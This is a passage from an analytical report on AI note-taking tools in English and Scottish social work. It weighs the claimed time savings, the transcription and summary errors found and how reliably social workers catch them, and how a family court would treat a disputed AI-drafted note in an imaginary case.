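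Councils tend to report savings near the top of that range from their own pilots. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes a trial with 20 staff in children's social care and its business support service. Practitioners reported saving about 11 hours a week, and total administrative time fell by 46%. Coram (2025) reported that in Kingston the time to write up a supervision session, in which a social worker discusses cases with a manager, fell from 40 minutes to under 10. Lancashire's estimate is the largest, at 225,000 hours a year across the council, but Potter did not explain how the council reached it.

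Swindon's pilot, which ran in adult social care from April to July 2024, has been the most influential. Community Care reported that the time to write up case notes after an assessment fell from four hours to one and a half. More than two years later, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) cited the same fall and, as if it were a further result, a 63% cut in administrative time. A fall from four hours to one and a half is a cut of 62.5%, so the two figures may be the same measurement reported twice.

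Assessment conversations in Swindon also became shorter, falling from 90 minutes to 35 according to Community Care, or to 30 according to the department. The department listed this among the successes in a press release that said staff would have more time with people. Social workers may have saved some of the time by no longer typing while the other person waited, but the person may also have said less. An anonymous reader commenting under Community Care's article could not see how the change was a benefit.

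Swindon was one of three councils where two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national body for AI research, evaluated the tool. They analysed usage and feedback from 91 staff, who rated it 4.26 out of 5 on average, and interviewed 11 of them. Beam, the tool's supplier, commissioned the work. The findings may still be right, and the interviewees were frank about faults, but councils still lack a large trial that a supplier has not paid for.

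Figures from probation help to check the scale of these claims. Probation officers, who supervise people serving sentences in the community, use a government tool called Justice Transcribe. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, presents the tool as a practical example for other public bodies in *Productivity improvement* (October 2026). According to Scottish Legal News' *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*, the auditors' case study put the potential saving at 450,000 staff hours a year. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* says more than 12,000 officers have the tool, so the saving would be about 37 hours a year for each officer, or roughly three-quarters of an hour a week.

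Even that figure is a projection. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), officials assumed that the tool saved around 10 minutes a meeting and multiplied this by 1.2 million meetings to get 200,000 hours, which they labelled "an illustrative estimate only". In an earlier release, the Ministry of Justice (2026) also warned that its full-year forecast did not measure observed time saved. Social workers may well save more than probation officers, since a family assessment takes longer to write than a note of a probation appointment. But nine or 11 hours a week is more than ten times the probation figure, so that claim needs correspondingly better evidence.

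### Attention, fuller records and accessibility

Social workers value the tools for helping them pay attention to people, as well as for saving time. One social worker in the Turing evaluation had a manager who used to type throughout supervision and spent "90% of the time looking at the laptop". Once a phone was recording, the two of them could simply talk. In Dumfries and Galloway, some staff thought that note-taking had used up 30% to 40% of the time in complex meetings. Bruff's interviewees also felt more present with children and families, and one used her spare time to message children about their day at school, beyond the contact that the law required. However, some social workers told Bruff's team that children who had bad memories of recorded police interviews were uncomfortable with a device in the room.

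Morgan believes that the tool has made case records more detailed, which matters to adults who grew up in care and later ask to read their files. This is plausible because a recording captures far more than anyone can write down while holding a conversation. However, he offered no comparison of old and new files, and a participant in the Turing evaluation said that the tool missed information when a team discussed several clients in one session.

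The tools remove a barrier for some staff. A social worker with ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis told the Turing researchers that an accurate, well-structured assessment could take a couple of days to write. The worker now talks to Magic Notes for 20 minutes, covering what the person said and their own analysis, then corrects the draft, which cuts the time by at least half. Social workers in Somerset with dyslexia or visual impairments also found their work more accessible, and the Department of Health and Social Care mentions staff whose first language is not English as another group the tools can help.

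This kind of dictation records the social worker's account of the visit, not the visit itself. In a later dispute, the audio would show only whether the tool had reproduced the social worker's words correctly, even if the council had kept it for years. The account of what the parent said would still depend on the social worker's memory.

### Who keeps the time, and do decisions improve?

So far, most of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study have decided for themselves how to use the time they save. One team leader said this could change if managers set higher caseloads or quicker appointments. Morgan said some areas had already treated the spare time as room for more cases, which he refused to do. Kingston looked for ways to put its savings into preventive services.

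Worcestershire has tied the tool to job cuts. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reported that the council was consulting on cutting the equivalent of 22 full-time posts in children's and adult social care. Social workers would use Beam Notes, which the council hopes will free 20% to 30% of their time, and AI would take on the administrative work. The council faces a £98m budget gap next year. Its deputy leader, Adam Kent, said that AI was a way to transform services, not remove staff, while the union Unison argued that the posts were critical to safeguarding. If the posts go and the tool saves less time than the council hopes, the remaining social workers will each have more paperwork and less time to check what the tool writes.

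Even when social workers keep the time they save, councils cannot tell from the hours alone whether children are better off. A social worker who saves three hours might visit a family twice instead of once and notice something important, or might finish at five o'clock for the first time in years. Both are worthwhile, but a timesheet would record them identically. To find out whether decisions had improved, a council would have to examine the decisions, for example by asking experienced social workers to judge assessments without knowing which ones a tool had drafted. Bruff said that some councils had carried out thorough evaluations, including with people who had been in care. Many others could not afford to, and because they had bought the tools to relieve a shortage of resources, they had good reason to measure efficiency first.

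Writing up a visit can also be part of making the decision, because the social worker has to choose what mattered and notice inconsistencies in the account. A tool that drafts the note from a recording makes some of those choices first. A social worker who talks to Magic Notes for 20 minutes still does this thinking aloud, but one who records the visit and receives a finished summary may do less of it.

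The older method was not necessarily better. Before the tools arrived, an overworked social worker might have scribbled a few lines during a visit and typed them up days later, after seeing several other families. Such notes leave things out and mix up who said what, and there is rarely a recording to check them against. Parker accepted that AI tools, used responsibly, may produce records as good as or better than "a stretched social worker's own notes". It would be unfair to judge the tools against a perfect record, because councils never had one.

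Jed Meers of the University of York has compared manual notes with AI summaries, but only by asking for people's opinions. In an experiment he described to the CELCIS webinar, English carers read one of three versions of an imaginary care assessment. The social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI summary and checked it, or used an AI summary with no mention of a check. Carers rated the checked summary above manual notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The version that didn't mention a check did worse on almost everything.

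A test of accuracy would need recordings of real visits, made with the families' agreement. One group of social workers could write their notes in the usual way while another used the tool. Researchers could then compare both sets of notes with the audio and count what each left out or added. Councils do not yet have that kind of evidence, and according to Parker, they lack even detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias.

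## What errors have been found in social work records, and do social workers catch them?

Nobody knows how often AI transcription tools put false statements into social work records. Most of the evidence comes from what social workers have told researchers. The fullest account is the Ada Lovelace Institute's February 2026 study, *Scribe and prejudice?*, which has the same title as Parker's article.

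### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

The researchers carried out their 39 interviews in 17 English and Scottish local authorities between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026). Oliver Bruff, who co-wrote the study, told the CELCIS webinar that most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools in adult or children's services. The rest were senior managers who buy or evaluate the tools, and experts from industry and universities. Fewer than 39 people, perhaps far fewer, were therefore describing their own work with children. Some reports instead describe all 39 interviewees as social workers.

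Parker's colleagues looked for participants in councils that were already piloting the tools. That made sense for a study of how people use them, but it left out councils that had decided against buying one. Bruff's list of interviewees also includes no parents or children. Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026) explains that the team sorted the answers by theme and drew five main findings.

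Interviews like these can show that a certain kind of error happens and how people deal with it, but not how often it happens. The 39 people interviewed were picked for their experience, so they are not a random sample of social workers. Nor are the errors they remember a random sample of errors, because people remember a startling invention longer than a wrong date. Bruff said that even the social workers who had gained the most from the tools had come across errors. This finding is more convincing because most of the social workers interviewed were very keen on the tools and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults.

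### What the tools got wrong

The most serious example is the invented suicidal ideation that Lefley cited. Bruff says the social worker checked the draft and removed the passage before it went onto the council's system. Some retellings obscure this, such as CARE's statement that false warnings of suicidal ideation "have been reported in official records", but Parker listed them among the errors that social workers had caught. The social worker's own account, in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, supports Bruff and Parker: "If I hadn't checked that and it had gone into the case note", there could have been "implications further on down the road". The example is evidence that a tool can invent something grave and that human review can catch it.

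Interviewees also told Bruff's team about misspelt names and records that named the wrong person, and one said that transcripts often contained "gibberish". Stephen Morgan of Dumfries and Galloway told the webinar that a wrong name on a formal record is "a cardinal sin", and that the name Neve has at least four spellings. Swapped names can do more damage than misspellings, which mostly cause offence. For example, a mother might describe what her ex-husband did and the note might name her new partner instead.

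Other drafts contained true but useless material, so they could be accurate and still fail as a record of the visit. Bruff described a document that mentioned the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed it to say that a child's parents were arguing intensely at home and that the child was distressed.

Morgan's experience suggests that some of this comes from the choice of template. If he uses Magic Notes' general meeting template, the note includes the weather and whether Liverpool won at the weekend. The template for formal supervision leaves the small talk out. But a template can't always separate small talk from important information. For example, a child who says the cat lives at Grandma's now may be telling the social worker that somebody has moved out.

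Several social workers disliked the language of the drafts, which they found "very academic and very formal" and less person-centred than good practice requires. One called the way her tool referred to children "horrific". Bruff thinks the models reproduce the language of their training data. Morgan's council tried to prevent this by giving Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to build its template on. Morgan expects a council that asks for a generic case note to get more stigmatising language. Such wording can do harm even when it is accurate, because a clinical phrase can make an ordinary bad week sound like a condition.

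CASCAIDr lists mistranscribed accents and dialects in addition to the problems in the study. Community Care reported that staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden, the three councils in the Alan Turing Institute researchers' evaluation, had also raised accuracy concerns in 2024.

### Errors in colleagues' notes

None of the social workers said that AI errors were getting into their own records, and they were confident that they caught them. But some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work and were worried. One described a colleague who had "not really proofread it properly", so that a child's file contained wrong names or someone talking about their cat.

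The first of these findings offers no reassurance, because social workers can't tell a researcher about errors they missed in their own notes. The reports about colleagues could instead overstate the errors caused by AI, because they are second-hand and people misspelt names in case files long before AI.

The errors that people noticed in colleagues' files are also the kind that someone who was not at the visit can spot. Such a reader can see that a cat doesn't belong in a child's record, and will recognise a wrong name if they know the family. But they would have no reason to question a false statement that an exhausted mother had thought about suicide, and they would not notice if the tool had left out an account of a child's distress. The known uncorrected errors are therefore probably more trivial than the unknown ones. Nobody knows how many serious errors have got through, and there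 may be very few.

Bruff said it was difficult to know how often the errors occur, since councils mostly measure time. Newcastle City Council acknowledged in an official record that wrong transcriptions or summaries could lead to unfair outcomes, particularly for people with strong accents or atypical speech. In response to this risk, it noted that Beam reports 98% transcription accuracy. If that means two words in every hundred are wrong, a 6,000-word visit would produce 120 wrong words, most of them harmless. The figure covers only the transcript, and the invented suicidal ideation appeared in a summary.

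According to Newcastle's record, Magic Notes transcribes with Deepgram's speech recogniser, falls back on OpenAI's Whisper, and uses an OpenAI language model to write the summary. The tests in which Whisper produced text from silence are therefore relevant to at least one council's tool, though Newcastle did not say how often the tool falls back on Whisper.

### How long do social workers spend checking?

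The companies Bruff's team interviewed all relied on human review, and social workers accepted this review as part of their professional duty. They agreed much less about what it involved. Some spent two minutes checking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the council's system. Others went through the draft line by line and saved no time. CASCAIDr mentions staff who spent an hour on it, and Parker says some spent hours.

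Reading a draft is quicker than checking it against the transcript or recording, but only the longer check could reliably show whether the draft matches what people said. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a social worker can read a summary of just under 500 words in two minutes. Reading the transcript of a 6,000-word visit would take 25 minutes, and replaying the visit would take as long as the visit did. Newcastle tells its staff to review the transcript and make any changes before they paste anything into the case system. A social worker who follows that instruction properly will lose a good part of the time the tool saved.

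How carefully social workers check probably depends on how risky they think the tool is. Parker's colleagues found that social workers' views of its reliability and accuracy "vary significantly", and that some were less aware of the possible harms than others. According to CASCAIDr, some practitioners and managers saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main danger was forgetting to press record. Social workers told Bruff's team that data protection was the risk to clients that concerned them most, but they generally trusted their council and the supplier to deal with it. They can't leave the checking to anyone higher up, because only the people at the meeting know what happened there.

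Managers can unintentionally make careful checking harder. Professional Social Work Magazine reported that one manager wanted to see whether the tool would let social workers go from one home visit a day to two. A second visit adds another draft to check and another conversation that the social worker could confuse with the first. One interviewee was seeing four times as many people a month. Another said the team mostly discussed how much time the tool had saved and seldom discussed quality. Bruff also heard of junior managers who set a minimum number of people for each social worker to see every week now that social workers had the tool.

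Bruff described "shadow adoption", in which social workers who aren't part of any pilot start using a tool like Copilot through a council-wide licence. They may be as careful as anyone else, but if the council doesn't know they are using the tool, it can't train them or check their notes.

Copying and pasting gives the social worker a chance to read the draft. Some councils have considered software that would transfer text from the transcription tool to the case system automatically. Morgan said he would refuse to use Magic Notes if it could do that, because a member of staff has to take responsibility for the record. His objection is reasonable, although a social worker in a hurry can paste a draft without reading it.

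### Why a fluent error is hard to catch

Harrington's point that plausible errors are the hardest to find applies to summaries as well as transcripts. A social worker who sees gibberish will stop and fix it, but a grammatical sentence that wrongly says a tired parent has low mood doesn't stand out from the rest of the note.

Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to check. To notice that the draft has left out the child's distress, the social worker has to remember it unprompted while reading a draft that draws their attention to the weather.

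Memory is a poor check on wording because people forget the exact words of a conversation much sooner than its general sense. A social worker who reads the draft straight after the visit may still remember the mother saying "I just want it to stop". By the next afternoon, after seeing two other families, they may remember only that she was exhausted and upset, which fits the true and false versions equally well. The draft may then shape what they remember her saying, much as the transcripts in Harrington's experiment influenced what people heard.

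Some social workers praised the tools for recording information "they might otherwise forget". These details are useful, but they are also the hardest to check, because a social worker who doesn't remember a remark can't tell from memory whether someone said it or the tool made it up.

Serious errors may also be rare enough to make people careless. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a serious error, and a social worker produces four drafts a week. They would meet one about every six months, and their many checks in between would find nothing important. When someone at the webinar asked Morgan whether staff would become complacent as the tools improved, he said that they can't and shouldn't, and that quality assurance has to be good enough to prevent it.

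Approving a draft can also take less thought than writing a note. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, describe writing as "part-and-parcel" of assessing people and forming professional judgements. A social worker writing a note has to recall the visit and decide what each sentence should claim, whereas one reviewing a draft starts with what the software selected and only has to change what seems wrong. Social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study worried that the tools took away their professional judgement and voice, according to the magazine of their professional association, BASW. Mma Ken-Akparanta, a social worker who has written for BASW in favour of the technology, thinks it improves social work only when combined with "the critical lens we bring to the work".

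There is little research on whether social workers become less critical of AI drafts as they use the tools more. Iriss, a Scottish charity that supports social services, has studied how AI affects practitioners' critical thinking and professional curiosity, and calls the existing literature limited. Social workers could partly protect themselves by writing down the few most important points of a visit before opening the draft, then comparing the two.

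### A hypothetical file of 150 notes

Even good review can leave a surprising number of files with an error in them, because a family's file contains many notes. The following example is hypothetical, and none of its figures comes from a study. Suppose that one AI draft in every 100 contains a serious invention, and that social workers catch 80% of these. The chance that any one finished note contains a serious invention is then 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%. For a file of 150 notes, which is about three a week for a year, the chance of at least one is:

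1 − (1 − 0.002)^150 ≈ 0.26

So about one file in four would contain a serious invention, even though 499 notes out of every 500 would not. The result changes a good deal with the two assumptions:

| Drafts with a serious invention | No review | Review catches 50% | Review catches 80% | Review catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 53% | 26% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 7% | 3% | under 1% |

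Councils don't know how often their own tools invent things or how often social workers catch the inventions. If inventions are as rare as one in 1,000, most files will be free of them even after hasty checking, but at one in 100, a careful read instead of a two-minute one would matter to many families.

The calculation also assumes that errors in different notes are independent, but they probably cluster in particular families' files. If a parent has a speech impairment or the television is always on, the audio would be hard to transcribe at every visit, and the same hurried social worker might check all the drafts. For the same total number of errors, clustering means that fewer families have errors in their files, but those families are likely to have several. That could be worse for them in court, where two false notes from different dates may seem to support each other.

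### Beam's reply

Beam responds to concerns about accuracy by saying that its tool produces first drafts, which practitioners should "review, edit and sign off" before the documents enter official records. It says some generic tools lack the built-in editing features that make this easy. The company also points to automated checks for hallucinations and its own evaluation of bias.

Calling the output a first draft is accurate and matches the rules in Newcastle and in Dumfries and Galloway. The term means that a social worker should check the output, but it has no effect on how well a tired one does so. It is also hard to reconcile with the large time savings that councils report for Magic Notes, because every minute of proper checking reduces them.

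The remark about generic tools suits Beam commercially, since its main rival in many councils is Microsoft's Copilot, but it may still be right. Parker notes that some dedicated suppliers have committed to designing a pilot and an evaluation with every council that uses their tool, whereas unapproved use of generic tools is less likely to be tested in this way.

An automated hallucination check that compares the summary with the transcript can find sentences with no basis in the transcript. The suicidal ideation in the Ada Lovelace Institute's example may have arisen this way. The check would be much less useful for the imaginary visit of 3 March, because the speech recognition program had already turned the mother's complaint about the father into "not be here", and the transcript would have appeared to support the summary. Detecting errors in the transcript itself is harder, as Barański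 and colleagues' tests showed. Before relying on Beam's check, a council would need to know what share of invented statements it finds and how often it raises a false alarm, because people will soon learn to ignore a check that mostly flags good sentences.

An evaluation of bias applies only to the model that the company tested. According to *How does the public feel about social workers using AI*, an assessment by the research and innovation foundation Nesta, Magic Notes was then running mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but also used Google's Gemini and other models, depending on the council. The choice of model matters because Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) found biased language in one model's summaries but not in the other's. A council can therefore infer little about one model from a good result for another, and suppliers replace their models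 often. Although Beam may well have done its evaluation carefully, a council choosing between tools needs somebody other than the seller to run the same test on all of them.

### How people judge checked and unchecked notes

Human review also matters to the people in the notes. In the experiment that Meers described to the CELCIS webinar, he and his colleagues surveyed 1,102 carers in England from an online panel, after excluding 25 who failed an attention check. Each carer read about Alex, an imaginary person with mobility problems who becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment at home. The researchers randomly assigned 358 carers to a version with typed notes, 378 to one with a checked AI summary and 366 to one with an unchecked AI summary.

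The carers then said how far they agreed with nine statements about the fairness of the process. The table shows net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) for five of them.

| Statement about the process | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the social worker enough to decide fairly | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
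| Saw Alex as a human being and more than a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

The unchecked summary scored significantly worse than both of the others on eight of the nine statements. The exception was the statement about whether the process collected only the minimum necessary information.

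In the published analysis, carers' ratings of typed notes and checked summaries showed no statistically significant difference on transparency or on information for a fair decision. Meers said at the webinar that the checked summary had done significantly better on both. The carers rated typed notes significantly higher for privacy, for treating Alex as a person and for keeping information to the minimum.

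In the third version, carers read that the social worker had used the summary "without manually checking its accuracy", although Meers described this version at the webinar as making no reference to a check. Carers were therefore disapproving of an admission that nobody had checked, which a real family is unlikely to hear. In the second version, the social worker made sure the summary reflected the discussion and corrected it where necessary. The experiment didn't test how carers would feel about a two-minute skim, which falls somewhere between the two.

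Meers and colleagues do not present the carers as a representative sample, and the scenario was an adult's request for support, which is very different from a child protection investigation. A parent who fears losing a child might care much more about the exact wording. The experiment also measured only whether a process seemed fair. Carers could not tell which of the three sets of notes was the most accurate, and a check that sounded careful could win their confidence without removing any errors.

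Nesta found similar attitudes when it held 18 discussion sessions about Magic Notes with 137 people, of whom 36 were receiving social care. Among the general public, 83% felt positive about social workers using the tool, as did 75% of those receiving care. Participants worried most about transcription errors and about social workers becoming complacent about correcting them. They knew that social workers were supposed to review every summary, and 89% thought human oversight was necessary. They also wanted spot checks and reviews by managers, which suggests that they did not entirely trust social workers to review the summaries. The groups that included people receiving care were more likely to question the accuracy of the notes social workers already take by hand.

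Some carers in Meers and colleagues' survey thought that, as a second check, the person the note is about should get a copy of the summary and a chance to correct it. In the imaginary case, Ms K would then have seen, within days of the visit on 3 March, the summary's statement that she had reported thoughts of not wanting to be here. She could have objected while the social worker still remembered the screaming baby and the tool still had the recording.

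## How does a family court decide what was said when the audio is gone?

Ms K, the mother in the imaginary case, might instead first see the sentence in June, among the court papers. She tells her solicitor that she never spoke of suicide. The tool deleted the recording on 2 April, but the judge still has to decide whether she did. In *Re B* (2008), Lord Hoffmann compared the law to a binary system. A court treats a disputed event as either having happened or not, and if the judge remains in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses the point.

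A court can still reach a decision without the recording, though Lefley's word "hamstrung" might suggest otherwise. But the decision is more likely to be wrong, in either direction.

### The burden and standard of proof

The local authority has the burden of proof, so Ms K does not have to show that the tool misheard her. In *Re B*, Baroness Hale called the standard "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", as quoted in Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008). The House of Lords rejected the argument, which lawyers had sometimes made, that a more serious allegation needed stronger proof, and the UK Supreme Court's *S-B (Children)* (2009) treated the question as settled. The rule also has a disadvantage for Ms K, because the local authority needs no stronger evidence to prove that she spoke of suicide than to prove that she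 missed an appointment.

*S-B* also gives Ms K some protection. The trial judge had thought a baby was at risk because there was a real possibility that his mother had injured his older brother. The Supreme Court held that this broke the rule in *Re H* about proven facts. By the same reasoning, a judge who finds it possible but not probable that Ms K spoke of suicide must disregard the remark when predicting what could happen to her children.

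The best-known warning about weak evidence comes from *Re A (A Child)* (Munby, 2015), a judgment by Sir James Munby, then President of the Family Division and the most senior family judge in England and Wales. Darlington council wanted to place a one-year-old boy for adoption, and his father wanted to bring him up. The council alleged, among other things, that the father had lied about being present, as a schoolboy, at a railway accident that killed two of his friends.

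The allegation came from a social worker's phone call to the police. In her chronology, she wrote that the police had "no evidence to support" the claim that he had been there. In a case note of the same date, apparently about the same call, she wrote that "it has been confirmed" that he was not. Only the second account would mean that he had lied. Neither Munby nor the council could tell which was correct. The social worker had gone on maternity leave, so Munby heard from her manager and her replacement. The council abandoned the allegation before the hearing ended, and Munby dismissed its applications and returned the boy to his father's care.

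This change in wording, made without AI, is much like the one that turned Ms K's "reported thoughts" into "disclosed suicidal ideation". Munby said that if a parent challenges a fact, the council must bring "proper evidence" of it. Much of what councils keep in their files is "second- or third-hand hearsay". A council that cannot call anyone with first-hand knowledge may be in great difficulty if the parent denies the allegation in the witness box.

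He also objected to allegations in the form "X reports that he did Y". A council should allege that he did Y, then prove it and explain why it matters. In Ms K's case, the council would have to allege that she had suicidal thoughts, not that she "reported" or "disclosed" them.

### Hearsay and the section 4 factors

The Civil Evidence Act 1995 defines hearsay as a statement made outside the witness box and offered as evidence of its truth. A social worker's visit note fits that definition, but Ms K's barrister cannot keep it out on that ground, because the *Children (Admissibility of Hearsay Evidence) Order 1993* makes hearsay about a child's upbringing, maintenance or welfare admissible in family proceedings. The 1995 Act also lets a court receive a public authority's records without further proof. A certificate signed by a council officer is enough to show that the note came from the council's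 file, though not that its contents are true.

The judge decides how much weight to give the note. Section 4 of the Act lists factors for weighing hearsay. They do not strictly apply to evidence admitted under the 1993 Order, but the Family Justice Council calls them a "useful framework". The factors give some odd results when applied to a note drafted by software.

One factor is whether the original statement was contemporaneous. Courts have trusted prompt notes because the writer still remembered the conversation. An AI tool can draft a note within minutes of a visit, but that doesn't show that the social worker checked it while they still remembered what was said. A better test is when the social worker read and corrected the draft, which might have been that afternoon or the following week.

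The court also considers whether anyone had a motive to misrepresent what happened. Barristers often attack a note by suggesting its author disliked the parent or wanted to justify a decision. In Ms K's case, the sentence would be false even if her social worker liked her and was entirely honest.

The judge can also consider whether the statement was "an edited account", or was made "in collaboration with another or for ...". Parliament had people in mind when it chose those words in 1995, but they also fit a summary that a language model wrote to a council's template and a social worker then edited. They give Ms K's barrister a respectable legal basis for asking how the tool works.

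The list also mentions multiple hearsay, in which a statement passes through several people. Under the Act, a court traces a statement of fact back to a person with personal knowledge of it. For most of the note, that person is Ms K or the social worker. Nobody had personal knowledge of the invented part, because a program generated those words from muffled sound. If the social worker adopts the whole note in the witness box, the court can treat it as her account, but she still has no personal knowledge of the invented part.

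Appeal judges have overturned findings when a trial judge accepted a note too readily. 4PB's *Re W (Fact Finding: Hearsay Evidence)* (2013), a case summary by a barristers' chambers, describes a social worker's note of a telephone call in 2003. A health visitor had rung about something a grandmother had supposedly reported about a girl who was around five in 1990. The grandmother denied in court that it had happened, and the social worker who took the call did not give evidence. The trial judge accepted the note as accurate, but the Court of Appeal ordered a rehearing, partly because her judgment did not address how old the note was, how little detail it gave, or how many people the story had passed through. A judge who relied on the sentence about Ms K would also need to explain why it should be believed.

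### Why notes made at the time carry weight

A social worker usually writes her note soon after a conversation she was present for, and she can answer questions about it. Courts have encouraged good notes for these reasons. In a 2002 case about a child called L, described by Social Work Today, the judge said that professionals should keep clear, accurate, full and balanced notes of all relevant conversations with family members, and told councils to disclose their key documents early. In *Re R*, also decided in 2002, the court wanted councils to be more willing to produce their notes of conversations they relied on as evidence, Community Care reported.

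These decisions assume that a person took the notes. A social worker who writes "Mum said she didn't want to be here" is claiming to have heard it. If she instead approves a tool's draft containing that sentence, she may be claiming only that nothing in it struck her as wrong. The two notes look the same in the court bundle, so the court can't give the second its proper weight unless it knows that a tool drafted it.

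### Ms K's denial with four kinds of evidence

What survives from the visit determines how well each side can test the other's account. The disputed sentence is "Mum is exhausted and reported thoughts of not wanting to be here." Ms K's solicitor can ask the council for anything it still holds about the visit, and the judge can order the council to produce it. The council can ask for Ms K's medical records, which might show a history of depression or nothing relevant.

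If the council has kept the audio, either side can ask for a fresh transcript from someone who has not read the note. This matters because Harrington's research suggests that people who have read a faulty transcript tend to hear its words in the recording. A careful listener may make out "his dad's" and "all week" beneath the baby's screaming. When the social worker hears the passage in court, she will probably accept that the summary is wrong. If the screaming drowns out everything, the listener can still report that several words are missing, which undermines the tool's version.

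The recording would not settle what Ms K meant. "I just want it to stop" could refer to the sleepless nights or to her life. The Family Justice Council points out that people may still need to give evidence about how to interpret a recording, even when everyone accepts that it is genuine.

The raw transcript reads "I'm worn out I just want it to stop not be here". If only that version survives, Ms K's barrister can show that it contains no clear report of suicidal thoughts and that the broken grammar after "stop" suggests missing words. Some speech recognisers attach a time to each word, so the solicitor should ask for those times too, since they might show a two-second gap at that point. The council's barrister can reply that a program with no stake in the case recorded "not be here" straight after "I just want it to stop". A judge could well find the allegation unproved. Ms K's position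 is worse if only the language model's tidied version survives, because it reads "I just want it to stop and not be here", a complete sentence that supports the summary.

When the court has only the edited summary, cross-examination is mostly about the social worker's habits. Ms K's barrister asks her when she opened the draft, how long she spent on it, how many families she saw that day and whether the system kept the version before her edits. An honest social worker may answer that she can't recall the exact words but would not have approved something untrue. This answer describes her usual practice, so it is only indirect evidence of what Ms K said.

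The social worker's actions after the visit may be more revealing. A social worker who hears the mother of a baby talk about suicide would normally ask her more about it, tell a manager and contact the GP or health visitor. If the file shows that she did none of this in the seven weeks before the assessment, she probably heard no such remark. But if she rang the GP that afternoon, Ms K's denial becomes hard to believe, and the GP's own record of the call would be stronger evidence than the summary, which the court bundle repeats six times.

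The social worker's handwritten notes would give the judge an account independent of the tool. Suppose she had written "worn out, up hrly, dad away all wk". The summary doesn't mention the father's absence, so the tool lost at least one remark. The notes also contain nothing about suicide. Social workers do not write everything down, but few would record that the father was away and omit that the mother was suicidal. If she had instead written "doesn't want to be here, asked re GP", the council would have strong evidence, because she wrote it before she saw the draft.

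Even poor handwritten notes can reveal something useful, as a case about two young siblings, M and N, shows. The council relied on a formal record that M had denied falling on to N, and medical experts used it to support their opinion that no such fall had happened. The judge, quoted by the family law blog Suesspicious Minds, described the social worker's handwritten notes as illegible and disjointed. They began with the words "Naughty step", which the social worker could not explain, and they showed that the child had said something and then corrected herself. The judge eventually found that the injury was an accident. By then the family had spent six months apart, according to Community Care's *Judge blasts social worker's 'wholly inappropriate' record-keeping*. A tidy AI summary with no handwritten notes behind it would have given the parents' lawyers much less to work with.

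The table gives the likely findings in Ms K's case and in an alternative version where she did speak of suicide and lies about it in court.

| What survives | Ms K never said it | Ms K said it and denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Not proved, unless a listener mishears the noisy passage | Proved, if the words are audible |
| Raw transcript | Probably not proved, if the gap is visible | Probably proved, especially if she spoke about it at length |
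| Edited summary only | Depends on the social worker's memory and what she did next | Depends on the social worker's memory and what she did next |
| Summary and jottings | Probably not proved, if the jottings cover the same moment without it | Probably proved, if the jottings mention it |

Lefley's warning concerns the cases where only the edited summary survives.

### When a court believes a false record

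The burden of proof protects Ms K less than it seems to. In theory, she wins if the judge can't decide between her and the note, but the judge is weighing a professional with no obvious reason to lie against a mother with a strong reason to deny the remark. Other professionals may also have already accepted the council's version. In *Re A*, the replacement social worker largely adopted her predecessor's factual assumptions, and the guardian described matters as "well documented" without analysing the documents.

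Ms K's denial can count against her. Darlington argued that the father in *Re A* "lacks honesty with professionals" and "minimises matters of importance". Munby said that councils often complain that a parent does not acknowledge something, but that if the parent disputes it, the council must first prove it. If the judge believes the false summary about Ms K, later reports may describe her truthful denial as a lack of insight into her mental health, adding a second concern about her.

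She may also never contest it. Parents sometimes concede lesser allegations so that the hearing can focus on the serious ones, and a solicitor might reasonably think one remark about exhaustion is not worth a day of cross-examination.

### When a parent falsely denies a true record

Parents could always deny what a social worker had written, but they usually had to claim that she misheard or lied. Now they can blame the AI tool without accusing anyone, and sometimes they are right. Parents who did say what was recorded can make the same claim, so the liar's dividend is a practical concern, though nobody has counted how many parents have tried it.

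False denials also hurt honest parents, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that councils hold 1,000 notes in which a parent speaks of suicide, and that 50 of them are false. All 50 of those parents deny the remark, and 95 of the other 950 falsely deny it too. If judges had only the note and the denial, and always believed the note, they would be right in 95 of the 145 disputes and wrong about 50 honest parents. If they always believed the parent, they would be wrong in 95 cases, some of which might involve children in real danger.

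Suppose that twice as many parents lie because there are no recordings. There would be 240 disputes, and honest parents would account for 21% of them instead of 34%. An honest parent would find it harder to be believed, although her own case had not changed.

According to Child Protection Resource, a website about child protection law, Mr Justice Jackson held in *Re BR* (2015) that the answer lies in the evidence and not in "the inherent probabilities". The evidence limits the liar's dividend. A parent who falsely denies a remark has to keep up the denial under cross-examination, and it will fail if the social worker rang the GP about the remark or the parent told a health visitor the same thing. The lie works best when the remark left no other trace. A remark invented by the AI tool leaves no other trace either, so a judge who treats the lack of any follow-up as a reason for doubt will protect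 honest parents but occasionally help a dishonest one.

### What is different from older disputes

Family courts have always made findings about conversations that nobody recorded. Most arguments between parents happen without a witness or recording, and social workers have given evidence from typed notes for decades. Judges compare accounts, look for other supporting evidence and assess the witnesses. On this argument, a missing recording leaves the court in the same position as before the tools arrived.

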